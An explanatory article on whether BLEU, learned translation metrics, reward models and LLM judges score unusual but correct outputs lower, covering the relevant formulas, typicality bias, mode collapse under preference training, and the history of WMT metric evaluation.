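# Do learned evaluators penalise unusual but correct outputs? Evidence from translation metrics, reward models and LLM judges

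## How translation metrics, reward models and LLM judges score text

A text evaluator is a program that rates the quality of a piece of writing, usually with a single number. Researchers built the early ones for machine translation, where a sentence has many acceptable translations and having people grade them all is slow and expensive. Developers of large language models (LLMs) now also use evaluators to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs, or to train models to produce high-scoring text more often. Both uses mean that an evaluator's flaws can affect the text people receive from LLMs.

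One suspected flaw in learned evaluators is a novelty penalty, meaning a lower score for an unusual output than for an equally good usual one. Much of the evidence comes from translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has for years collected human ratings of translations and checked evaluators against them. Language-model training uses reward models and LLM judges. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and translation metrics do much the same job. But they score text in different ways, so an unusual text could lose points for different reasons.

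### References and BLEU

The oldest method compares the machine's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. The closer the output is to the reference, the higher the score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for most language pairs in the 2025 WMT evaluation, professional translators wrote the references without starting from machine output.

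A reference is one of many valid answers, and references tend to resemble each other. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, attribute this to "translationese", the traces of the source language that translators leave in word order and vocabulary. One of their examples is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The typical German translation keeps the English order, with the bells first. A linguist's paraphrase starts with the problems in Harlem's churches, which then make the bells fall silent. Both are good German, but a machine translation worded like the second would share few word sequences with the first. References can also be wrong. In WMT's expert annotations for 2022 to 2024, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of reference segments,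 depending on the language pair. The human reference did not rank first in any of the three pairs from 2024.

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, measures how close a candidate translation is to a reference by counting the *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) they share. For each *n* from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the precision *pₙ*, the share of the candidate's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so each *n*-gram is counted as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate that was just the word "the" repeated eight times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the".

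Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since two safe words can match perfectly. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Suppose a vote and a resignation in a news story happened on the same Friday. The reference translation, in lower case and without punctuation, is "the minister resigned on friday after the vote". Three candidate translations score as follows.

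| Candidate | Correct? | *p₁* | *p₂* | *p₃* | *p₄* | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister resigned on friday before the vote | no | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| the minister resigned on friday following the vote | yes | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| following friday's ballot the minister stepped down | yes | 2/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the four fractions multiply to 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.59, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths match. BLEU treats "before" and "following" identically because neither matches "after". The third candidate shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its three-word fraction is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

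That zero arises partly from scoring a single sentence with BLEU, which was designed for whole test sets. On a test set, the program pools the counts over all sentences before taking the mean, so an exact zero is rare. For single sentences, implementations usually smooth the zero counts. SacreBLEU, the standard package, by default counts the first *n*-gram length with no matches as half a match and the next as a quarter. With that smoothing and a brevity penalty of about 0.87, the third candidate scores 0.11, still far below the mistranslation. Pooling doesn't close the gap either, because only 3 of the candidate's 22 *n*-grams match, compared with 17 of 26 for the mistranslation.

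*JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that BLEU and chrF, which counts runs of characters instead of words, are still widely used despite their known sensitivity to valid paraphrase. BERTScore instead uses a pretrained language model to represent each word in context as a vector. It then matches words whose vectors are close, so "ballot" can earn some credit when the reference has "vote".

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

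A learned metric is a translation metric trained on human quality ratings. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes such a metric as a function *M*(*src*, *mt*, *ref*) that maps a source sentence, a machine translation and, optionally, a reference translation to a real number. Developers train the model on rated translations to reduce the squared error (*M* − *h*)², where *h* is the human rating.

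COMET-22, a widely used translation metric, is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained multilingual language model. It encodes the source, the translation and the reference as vectors and predicts a rating from all three. It was trained on ratings from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019 and one further collection. Newer metrics use the same approach with larger base models. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, for example, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 3 model on publicly available WMT data.

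The ratings come in several forms. Under MQM, annotators mark each error and its severity, and each error lowers the score, generally by 1 point if minor and 5 if major. Under ESA, annotators mark errors and then set a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). Raters often disagree, so learned metrics are fitted to quite noisy scores. Tan and Monz cite rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.45 between raters on high-quality MQM data, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

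Quality estimation scores a translation from the source text alone, without a reference. CometKiwi, the best-known system that does this, is trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. Without a reference, the candidate about "friday's ballot" cannot lose points for differing from one, but it can still lose points if the model has learned from the rated examples to associate that sort of phrasing with low ratings.

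### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

Outside translation, the only data available is often a record of which of two answers somebody preferred, with no reference or rating scale. A reward model turns such preferences into a score that developers can use for training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer added to a language model converts its final internal state into one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*.

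The link from preferences to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has a positive strength *p* and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*). Writing each strength as *eʳ* lets the score *r* take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the first item's strength then gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

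Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

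The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the loss, so a reward of 4 on one prompt and a reward of 2 on another are not directly comparable. A test for a novelty penalty therefore has to compare an unusual and a usual answer to the same prompt. The loss also contains no term for why an annotator preferred an answer, so a preference based on familiar phrasing is treated the same as one based on accuracy or politeness.

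Tan and Monz applied this loss beyond chatbots, to train a translation metric. They added a margin so that a large gap in human ratings requires a large gap in scores. They also had to penalise scores outside the range from −3 to 3, because widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss a little further, and the scores kept growing in their runs.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the text and instructions for judging it. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the model must compare two answers to a user's question on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignoring their order and length. It must then explain its judgement briefly and choose A, B or a tie. Because creativity is one of the criteria, this judge should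 in principle credit an original answer.

In translation, LLM judges more often grade one output at a time. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) entered WMT's 2026 evaluation with little more than a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model scores each segment without a reference and doesn't list errors or give reasons. This is both quality estimation and LLM judging, two categories that now overlap heavily. The judge in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, applies a rubric of explicit criteria and uses a reference when one exists. Other judges first mark individual errors, as human MQM annotators do.

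### Three senses of "unusual"

The word "unusual" covers at least three properties of a text, and which of them can cost it points depends on the evaluator.

BLEU measures only how far a translation is from the references.

A text can also be improbable under a language model. The standard measure is surprise, the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

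Perplexity is the exponential of this figure. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Reward models and LLM judges are both built from language models, so they may penalise text that is unusual in this sense. A preference for the more probable of two texts of equal quality is called a typicality bias.

A text can also be unusual in the sense that it differs from the evaluator's training data. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, points out that learned metrics are trained on routine translation quality. A meme caption may be idiomatic and still resemble nothing that the metric's raters scored. This sense does not apply to BLEU, which has no training data.

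The minister example shows that distance from the reference, improbability under a language model and distance from a metric's training data can vary separately. "Following friday's ballot the minister stepped down" is far from the reference, but it is ordinary newspaper English, so a language model would probably give it a reasonable probability and a metric trained on news translation should handle it. If the source is instead a nonsense rhyme and the reference reads "the moon resigned on friday after the vote", an identical candidate is at distance zero from the reference but highly improbable. "minister quit fri after the vote lol" resembles many online posts, so a web-trained language model may well give it a reasonable probability, though it is far from the sentences in COMET-22's training set.

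The same split appears in real translation systems. Freitag and colleagues recount earlier comparisons of systems with and without back-translation, which creates extra training data by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. Both kinds can reach similar BLEU scores, but those with back-translation produce more fluent text, as judged by human readers and as measured by a language model's probabilities. Testing whether unusual outputs score lower therefore requires specifying which kind of unusual is meant.

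### Novelty penalty, inconsistency and insensitivity

An evaluator has a novelty penalty if, over many pairs of equally good translations of the same source, it scores the unusual translation clearly lower on average than the usual one. It is inconsistent if the score differences scatter widely on both sides of zero, so that rewording changes the score but in no particular direction. It is insensitive if its score hardly changes when the translations differ in quality.

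BLEU has at least two of these faults, and the table of candidates shows them separately. BLEU is insensitive because it gives "before" and "following" the same score of 0.59, although one of them reverses the order of events. It also penalises distance from the reference, since one correct candidate scores 0.59 and the other scores 0. Comparing the mistranslation at 0.59 with the correct sentence at 0 gives a more striking contrast, but it combines both faults.

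Learned metrics can be insensitive too. Kim and colleagues kept each translation fixed and damaged only the reference, so that any movement in the score had to come from the damage. Heavy typing errors in the reference, which leave its meaning intact, moved the score of MetricX-24 by 8.1 points on average. Adding or removing a negation, which reverses the meaning, moved it by 1.2. (The typing errors covered between 30% and 90% of the reference, so the doses are not equal, but the ordering is still the wrong way round.)

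Inconsistency is a more familiar complaint about LLM judges. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to GPT-5.2 for marking errors in English–Russian translations. Its agreement with expert annotators, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 39.3 with detailed definitions and examples, 31.2 without the examples, and 34.2 with a much shorter prompt. It was about equally accurate at choosing the better of two translations with all three prompts. An inconsistent evaluator will underrate some good, original translations, even if it overrates others just as often. A few striking cases are therefore weak evidence of a penalty.

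A fair test has to hold quality fixed, because errors also make a text unusual, and an evaluator should mark those down. Researchers can have people reword a text and check that the meaning survived, or compare outputs that human raters scored equally. Both methods depend on the raters, who may themselves mark down unusual wording. When Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to paraphrase two sets of reference translations as heavily as possible, human ratings of accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.8 for one set and from 86.7 to 80.8 for the other. Some of the paraphrases may have lost meaning, but the researchers suspect that part of the drop came from the rating method, because a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check. If raters do mark down unusual wording, an unusual text with the same rating as a usual one is actually better, and a test that matches texts on ratings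 will miss any penalty that the evaluator shares with the people who rated its training data.

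## Why an evaluator might mark down an unusual but correct answer

A novelty penalty could come from the references an evaluator compares a text with, a shortage of rated examples like that text, or the raters' tastes. Each cause would affect different texts and need a different fix, so an experiment that finds a penalty can also help identify its cause.

### Incomplete references

The reference argument starts from how many correct translations a sentence can have. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built an annotation tool that stores alternative wordings compactly, so one record covers an exponential number of translations. They found that naturally occurring sentences have billions of correct translations. For example, ten independent choices among eight wordings each give a sentence 8¹⁰ versions, or about 1.07 billion.

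A test set lists only one or a few of a sentence's correct translations. BLEU and similar metrics score a translation by its overlap with that list, so an accurate and fluent translation loses points for wording the list lacks, as Owczarzak (2008) complained.

By itself, though, the argument implies low scores for nearly every correct translation, including ordinary ones. It implies a penalty on unusual wording only if reference writers mostly make the same common choices. Suppose 70% of translators would render a phrase as A, 20% as B and 10% as C, all equally good, and that a candidate earns credit only if its wording appears in at least one reference. The chance of earning credit is then as follows.

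| Wording | 1 reference | 4 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% of translators) | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| B (20%) | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| C (10%) | 10% | 34% | 65% |

C trails A by 60 points with one reference, by 65 with four and by 35 with ten. Commissioning a few more references in the usual way therefore does little for the rarest wording, because most of the new ones repeat A or add B. References that deliberately avoid the common wording, like the paraphrases that Freitag and colleagues commissioned, should help more. (All-or-nothing credit exaggerates the gaps. BLEU gives partial credit for shared words.)

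On this account, the penalty depends on the reference rather than the text. If the only reference uses wording C, C scores well and A scores worse. Quality estimation systems and LLM judges without a model answer have no reference to compare against, so any penalty they apply must have another cause.

The argument is weakest for metrics that don't treat overlap with the reference as a proxy for quality. BLEU does so by design, but a learned metric such as COMET-22 need not. If the people who rated its training data often gave high marks to translations far from the reference, the metric should give little weight to that distance, though this has to be tested. Even with BLEU, a penalty that lowers every system's score by about the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The ranking goes wrong only when some systems use more unusual wording than others.

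### Shrinkage towards the average

The human ratings used to train learned metrics and reward models are noisy, partly because the same person may rate the same outputs differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, notes that raters often agree too little with each other on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits how much a reward model can learn from their ratings.

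When ratings are noisy and examples are few, the most accurate estimate of quality lies between the ratings and the overall average. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average "shrinkage".

Suppose the average quality of all texts is 60, and each rating equals the text's true quality plus a random error. Let the error have the same variance, *v*, as quality itself. Now take a rare feature, such as an odd word order, that *n* of the rated training examples share. Averaging *n* ratings reduces the error variance to *v*/*n*, a standard result that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) derives for preference labels. If the average of those ratings is *h̄*, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

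$$\hat q = 60 + \frac{v}{v+v/n}\,(\bar h-60) = 60+\frac{n}{n+1}\,(\bar h-60)$$

If texts with the feature have a true quality of 90, then on average *h̄* is 90 and the estimate is 60 + *n*/(*n* + 1) × 30. If their true quality is 30, the estimate is on average 60 − *n*/(*n* + 1) × 30.

| Rated examples with the feature | Estimate if true quality is 90 | Estimate if true quality is 30 |
|---|---|---|
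| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 45 |
| 9 | 87 | 33 |

Noisier ratings strengthen the pull. If the error variance is four times the variance of quality, the fraction becomes *n*/(*n* + 4), and the estimate for the good feature is only 66 after one example and about 81 after nine.

Shrinkage therefore leads an evaluator to score good unusual outputs too low and bad unusual outputs too high. Whether this appears as a novelty penalty depends on the texts in the test. In a pair of excellent translations, the unusual one will score lower, but in a pair of poor ones it will score higher. A test set that mixes both could show no penalty on average, even though the evaluator underrates every good and original translation in it. The effect also matters when a developer uses the scores to choose between candidates. An unusual candidate of quality 90 that scores 60 loses to a routine one of quality 75, which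 scores about 75 because it resembles thousands of rated examples. An unusual candidate of quality 30 also scores 60, so it beats a routine one of quality 50.

If this is the cause, rating more unusual texts should remove the penalty. Text generators show a comparable pattern. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that models fine-tuned on limited data can vary their answers too little or too much, depending on the model and the dataset. In both cases, more data moved the variety closer to the human level.

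However, a neural network does not apply this formula. Under the formula, an unfamiliar feature moves the estimate back to the average of all texts, whereas a network extrapolates from the training examples that the new text resembles. If most of the odd phrasing in the training data came from broken machine output with an average quality of 40, a good text with new odd phrasing might get 40 instead of 60, while a good routine text would get its full score. That would be a real novelty penalty, and such training data is plausible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of LLM judges, cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. An evaluator fitted to such data would usually be right to give odd text a low score, but it would underrate the good exceptions.

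The argument also applies less directly to reward models. The Bradley–Terry loss does not pull scores towards an average, and in Tan and Monz's experiments it pushed them towards the extremes. For LLM judges not trained on ratings, *n* is undefined.

### A taste for typical text among the raters

More ratings would not help if the raters themselves preferred familiar wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that they do, citing psychological findings that people like what they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect) and that text that is easy to process seems truer and better (processing fluency). Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve such a bias, because it accurately reflects the raters' choices.

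Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is its probability under a base model, meaning a language model that has had no preference training. (They add a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons.) A positive α is a typicality bias. If two answers are equally good and one is seven times as probable, the probable one scores α log 7, or about 1.95α, higher.

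To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of answers of equal quality, which they drew from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset collected at Nvidia. An in-house model wrote four answers to each of 10,459 prompts, and about 200 annotators rated every answer separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as true quality and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that uses the difference in those averages to predict which answer was rated more helpful.

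The estimates in *Verbalized Sampling* are 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rises by 17 percentage points with Llama and 19 with GLM when the answer goes from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. A second fit, which used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a predictor, gave 0.46 and 0.49.

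Zhang and colleagues also checked how often a base model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Across five smaller base models and four preference datasets, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% (chance would be 50%). This is much weaker evidence. The two answers in a pair were not equal in quality, so the rate could exceed 50% just because better answers tend to be more probable. Also, in one of the datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers instead of people.

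### Is a probable text simply a clearer one?

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, for example in coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as "consistency and clarity of expression". In their data, coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, second only to correctness at 0.85. The pairs used for the main estimate of α could differ in coherence by any amount. To measure the coherence of their trained models automatically, Wang and colleagues used perplexity under a base model, treating lower perplexity as greater coherence. So the quantity that α multiplies is also an accepted, if rough, measure of one part of quality.

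Suppose that for each unit of average log-probability, greater clarity raises the rating by *c* and the raters' bias towards familiar text raises it by *b*. The regression estimates only the sum, *b* + *c*, so it can't separate the two effects. Only *b* is a novelty penalty, because an evaluator should mark down an unclear answer.

A sizeable *c* is plausible because all the answers came from a single 43-billion-parameter model, sampled at random with some restriction to the likelier tokens. An improbable answer in HelpSteer is therefore more often an unlucky draw than original writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that human writing is not the most probable text under a model, so being hard to predict is not a defect in itself. But it also notes that raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more frequent, is only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly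 related to incoherence.

Length may also add to the estimate. Longer answers tend to have a higher average log-probability, because later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict. Annotators also rated more verbose answers as somewhat more helpful, with a correlation of 0.26.

HelpSteer already contains the ratings for a stricter test, which would match pairs on coherence and verbosity as well as correctness. An α well above zero in that test would be much better evidence of bias, but not conclusive, since some text is clear partly because it is familiar. Clarity of that kind is a merit in a summary or a set of instructions, but it may not be in a poem. HelpSteer leans towards tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extraction, so its α may be weak evidence of how raters treat unusual literary writing.

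### What training does with the bias

A small α can matter a good deal once developers train a model on the reward. The standard objective, which Song sets out, is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, the trained model π should maximise

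$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows in a short proof. Substituting the biased reward turns the term α log π_ref into a power of π_ref:

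$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the quality term is the same for all three and cancels. With α = β the exponent is 2, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the squares 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01.

| Reference model | α = 0 | α = β | α = 3β |
|---|---|---|---|
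| 70% | 70% | 91% | 99.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.04% |

Without the bias, training leaves the three answers in their original proportions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this in general for answers with equal reward. With the bias, the trained model drops good answers because they were less common to begin with, resulting in mode collapse. A corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. Every answer in the last column does have a nonzero probability, but the third would appear only about once in 2,400 attempts.

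The loss of variety in trained models is well documented, but it does not by itself show that raters are biased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but developers have to tune. This is compatible with the α = 0 column, because that column assumes a positive β and training that reaches the exact optimum. If β is zero, a model that always gives the first answer earns as much reward as one that uses all three.

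The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula's units. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is *T* times the average for an answer of *T* tokens. The exponent should therefore be 1 + α/(*T*β). HelpSteer answers average 497 characters, or perhaps 110 tokens. Two settings that Wang and colleagues used for their own comparison models give a sense of the range of β. They used 0.005 with PPO, an algorithm that trains against a separate reward model, and 0.2 with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs.

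| | Exponent at α = 0.57 | 70%, 20% and 10% become |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.005, *T* = 110 | 2.0 | 91%, 7%, 2% |
| β = 0.2, *T* = 110 | 1.03 | 71%, 20%, 10% |
| β = 0.2, without dividing by *T* | 3.9 | 99%, 1%, 0.1% |

These figures are rough because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. The same estimate of α implies either severe concentration or hardly any, depending on a setting that developers choose. The estimate also implies that short answers should lose more variety than long ones. At 20 tokens and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.14.

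### Asking for a distribution of answers

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way around the collapse that needs no retraining. Their method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for a joke, it gives the most typical joke, and if asked for a list, it gives a typical list, whose items carry equal weight. If asked for a distribution, its typical response can approximate the spread of answers in the base model, provided the stated probabilities are accurate.

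The experiments tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes with a range of commercial and open models. An embedding model measured the similarity between answers, and variety is 100% minus the average similarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality on a 100-point scale.

| Task | | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
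| | quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| | quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| | quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Asking for five answers with their probabilities raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over single requests, while graded quality fell slightly. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters found a similar pattern for jokes, where variety on a scale from 1 to 4 rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with the list alone and to 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, the list alone made almost no difference (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised variety to 3.06. The human raters scored only variety. The quality scores come from an LLM judge, which may itself favour predictable text.

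The prompt's success shows that trained models can still produce varied answers. It is only weak evidence that typicality bias is why they usually don't, because the prompt should work on a collapsed model whatever caused the collapse.

It is also unclear whether verbalized sampling works better than simpler prompts. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 78% of the valid ones with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 92%.

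## Agreement with human raters: the record of translation metrics since 2002

The usual argument for trusting a metric is that its scores agree with human ratings. This agreement depends on the test translations as well as the metric, so the same metric can look excellent in one test and poor in another. A metric that severely penalised unusual translations could still agree well with raters if few of the test translations were both unusual and good.

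### Measuring agreement

WMT tests metrics at two levels. The system-level test checks whether a metric ranks whole translation systems, by their average scores on a test set, as human raters do. The segment-level test checks whether the metric ranks single translations as the raters do.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, trace how WMT's measures changed. From 2014 the official system-level measure was Pearson's correlation. For systems with human scores *hᵢ* and metric scores *mᵢ*, whose averages are *h̄* and *m̄*, it is

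$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\;\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

Kendall's τ is a traditional measure of segment-level agreement. It counts the pairs of translations that the metric and the raters rank in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). Then τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), and a metric that ranks pairs at random scores about 0.

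*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) argued that developers mostly need to know which of two systems is better. It therefore used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters do. Without ties, this equals (1 + τ)/2, so guessing gives 50%.

Pairwise accuracy treats a near tie between two systems like a clear win. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted in 2024, compares levels of confidence instead. Resampling the human scores gives a probability *pᴴ* that one system is better than the other, and resampling the metric's scores gives a second probability, *pᴹ*. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, write the measure for *K* systems as

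$$\text{SPA}=1-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\,p^{H}_{ij}-p^{M}_{ij}\right|$$

Three imaginary pairs show the difference.

| Raters' confidence that A beats B | Metric's confidence | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.47 |

For segments, WMT's 2025 evaluation used a form of pairwise accuracy that compares only translations of the same source and gives credit for correctly predicted ties. Lavie and colleagues included a dummy metric that uses only the source sentence. It scored 0.509 on SPA, about what guessing gives, and 0.193 on segments. Because it gives every translation of a source the same score, it can be right only when the raters tied, so they tied on roughly a fifth of the pairs.

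### BLEU and systems built differently

Four years after BLEU appeared, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU* (2006) that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

One of their arguments concerns word order. The correct candidate "the minister resigned on friday following the vote" scored 0.59 against the reference "the minister resigned on friday after the vote". It matches the reference in two stretches, "the minister resigned on friday" and "the vote", with "following" between them. BLEU counts matching stretches but ignores their order, so the three pieces can be arranged in any of six orders without changing the score. "Following the vote the minister resigned on friday" therefore scores 0.59, as does the garbled "the vote following the minister resigned on friday". In general, a candidate with *k* words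 and *b* matching word pairs splits into *k* − *b* pieces, which can be arranged in (*k* − *b*)! orders. For a 20-word sentence with 10 matching pairs, that is about 3.6 million orders, none of which scores lower than the original.

This is another case of insensitivity. Their other objection describes something closer to a novelty penalty. Rule-based systems, which translate with hand-written dictionaries and grammars, tended to get low BLEU scores even when human raters ranked them highly. Competing statistical systems learned phrases from existing human translations, so they were more likely to reproduce the wording of a human reference.

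Mathur and colleagues suggest that these rule-based systems may explain why BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings of English–German and German–English translation for most of 2006 to 2012. By 2016 few rule-based systems were still entering WMT, and raters mostly preferred statistical systems to them. Nearly all later entrants were neural, and most metrics correlated well with human ratings of them. BLEU had hardly changed since 2002, and its correlation with human ratings improved at least partly because the systems it underrated had left the competition.

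### One weak system can make a metric look good

Suppose five systems receive these scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 40 |
| Metric | 33 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 10 |

The metric ranks systems A to D in the reverse of the raters' order, yet its correlation with the raters' scores is 0.98 because both score system E far below the rest. Without E, the correlation is −1. Pairwise accuracy is less distorted by E. It is only 40%, because the metric orders the four pairs that include E correctly and the other six incorrectly.

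Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data. They removed two outliers from the 22 English–German systems and recalculated the correlations.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM (neural, trained on ratings) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 (vector similarity to the reference) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 (vector similarity to the source) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

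With all the systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as the newer metrics. YiSi-2 also looked respectable, but it had only detected one terrible system. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. In Gujarati–English, most metrics overrated one poor system, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

Outliers can be hard to detect using the standard deviation because they inflate it. In the five-system example, the standard deviation of the human scores is 18.6, so E lies only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues instead measured each system's distance from the median. Their unit was the median of these distances multiplied by 1.483, which matches a standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the example, the median score is 81 and the median distance is 1, so E is about 28 units away, well beyond their cutoff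 of 2.5.

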